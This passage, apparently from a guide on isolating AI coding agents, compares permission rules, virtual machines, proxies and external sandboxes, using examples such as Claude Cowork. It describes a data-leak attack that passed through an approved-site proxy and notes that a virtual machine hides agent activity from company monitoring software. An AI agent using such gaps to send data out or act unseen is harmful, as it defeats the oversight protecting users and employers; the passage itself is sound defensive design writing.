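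Roy also recorded that the permission rules refused 64 commands in seven weeks. Of these, 54 were lines that chained several commands together. Only one command in each such line broke a rule, but the harness refused the whole line, so a forbidden deletion before a build also stopped the build. None of the 64 refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files. An operating-system sandbox, by contrast, refuses only the forbidden access and lets unrelated commands run.

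A separate account could build the program and send the agent a filtered result. But compiler errors often quote the line that caused them, so the filter must either expose some of the protected code or remove lines the agent may need to fix the error. Roy accepts the leak because the agent needs the error messages to do its job.

Maya has the same problem with passwords. If her tests read a database password from a file, a sandbox that lets them read it also lets the agent's other commands read it. She could give the test database a password that works nowhere else, so that a leak would do little harm.

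### Virtual machines

A virtual machine depends less on long lists of rules because it starts without the user's files. Anthropic chose one for Claude Cowork, partly because Cowork's users may not be able to judge a shell command. Users can share a folder as read-only, with full write access, or with permission to change files but not delete them.

At first, Cowork's agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could grant it an exception. Claude Code's harness, by contrast, runs outside the sandbox and decides whether to sandbox each command. Under Cowork's stricter design, if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside, which it says had little effect on security.

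Companies found that isolating Claude in a virtual machine, which protects employees' files, also makes it harder for the company to notice when something has gone wrong. Many companies use security software that monitors the programs on each employee's computer for suspicious behaviour. Cowork's virtual machine appears to this software as a single process, and the software can't monitor what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

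A virtual machine can solve the Docker problem. Lee, in *Agentic coding techniques*, uses Docker Sandboxes, which gives the agent a virtual machine with its own copy of Docker. The agent can then start containers for its tests without access to the Docker service on the laptop. But according to Docker, the agent can't directly reach services on the laptop from inside the virtual machine, so Maya would have to arrange access to her database or start a second one.

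### What an approved site allows

Neither a sandbox nor a virtual machine can stop data from leaving through a connection that its rules permit. The attack on Cowork succeeded this way because the proxy checked only whether the address was on the approved list.

Anthropic had thought of the list of approved sites as a set of safe destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function the site offers. If Maya approves GitHub so that her agent can download code, she may also be allowing it to publish code there.

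The session-token check that fixed Cowork runs inside the virtual machine, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Anthropic applies a similar idea to git in the cloud version of Claude Code, where a proxy can check that the agent is pushing to the right branch before adding the real GitHub credential.

Checks like these are safer than a list of sites, but someone has to write them for each service, and new security code can have flaws. Anthropic found that the established parts of its sandboxes held up well, but the proxy it built itself failed.

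### External sandboxes

Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (November 2026) presents a design that resembles Cowork's second version but works with several coding agents. The agent runs outside the sandbox and sends code to a separate server, which runs it inside. Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three such servers. Pi, Claude Code and Codex can use them through the same interface, so a developer can change the sandbox without changing the agent.

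The servers include an optional proxy with a list of approved sites, which the user can edit while the sandbox is running. The proxy can also replace a placeholder credential with the real one as a request leaves the sandbox. If Maya's tests call a payment service, they could use her account without storing her key in a file or variable the agent can read. The agent could still misuse the account while the connection was open, so she would want a key with limited permissions.

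An external sandbox restricts only the code that the agent sends to it, so the harness's own file tools still run with Maya's rights. Zed similarly warns that its built-in sandbox covers the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools but not its editing tool or the add-on servers it connects to. Maya would need to turn off any tools outside the sandbox or restrict them separately.
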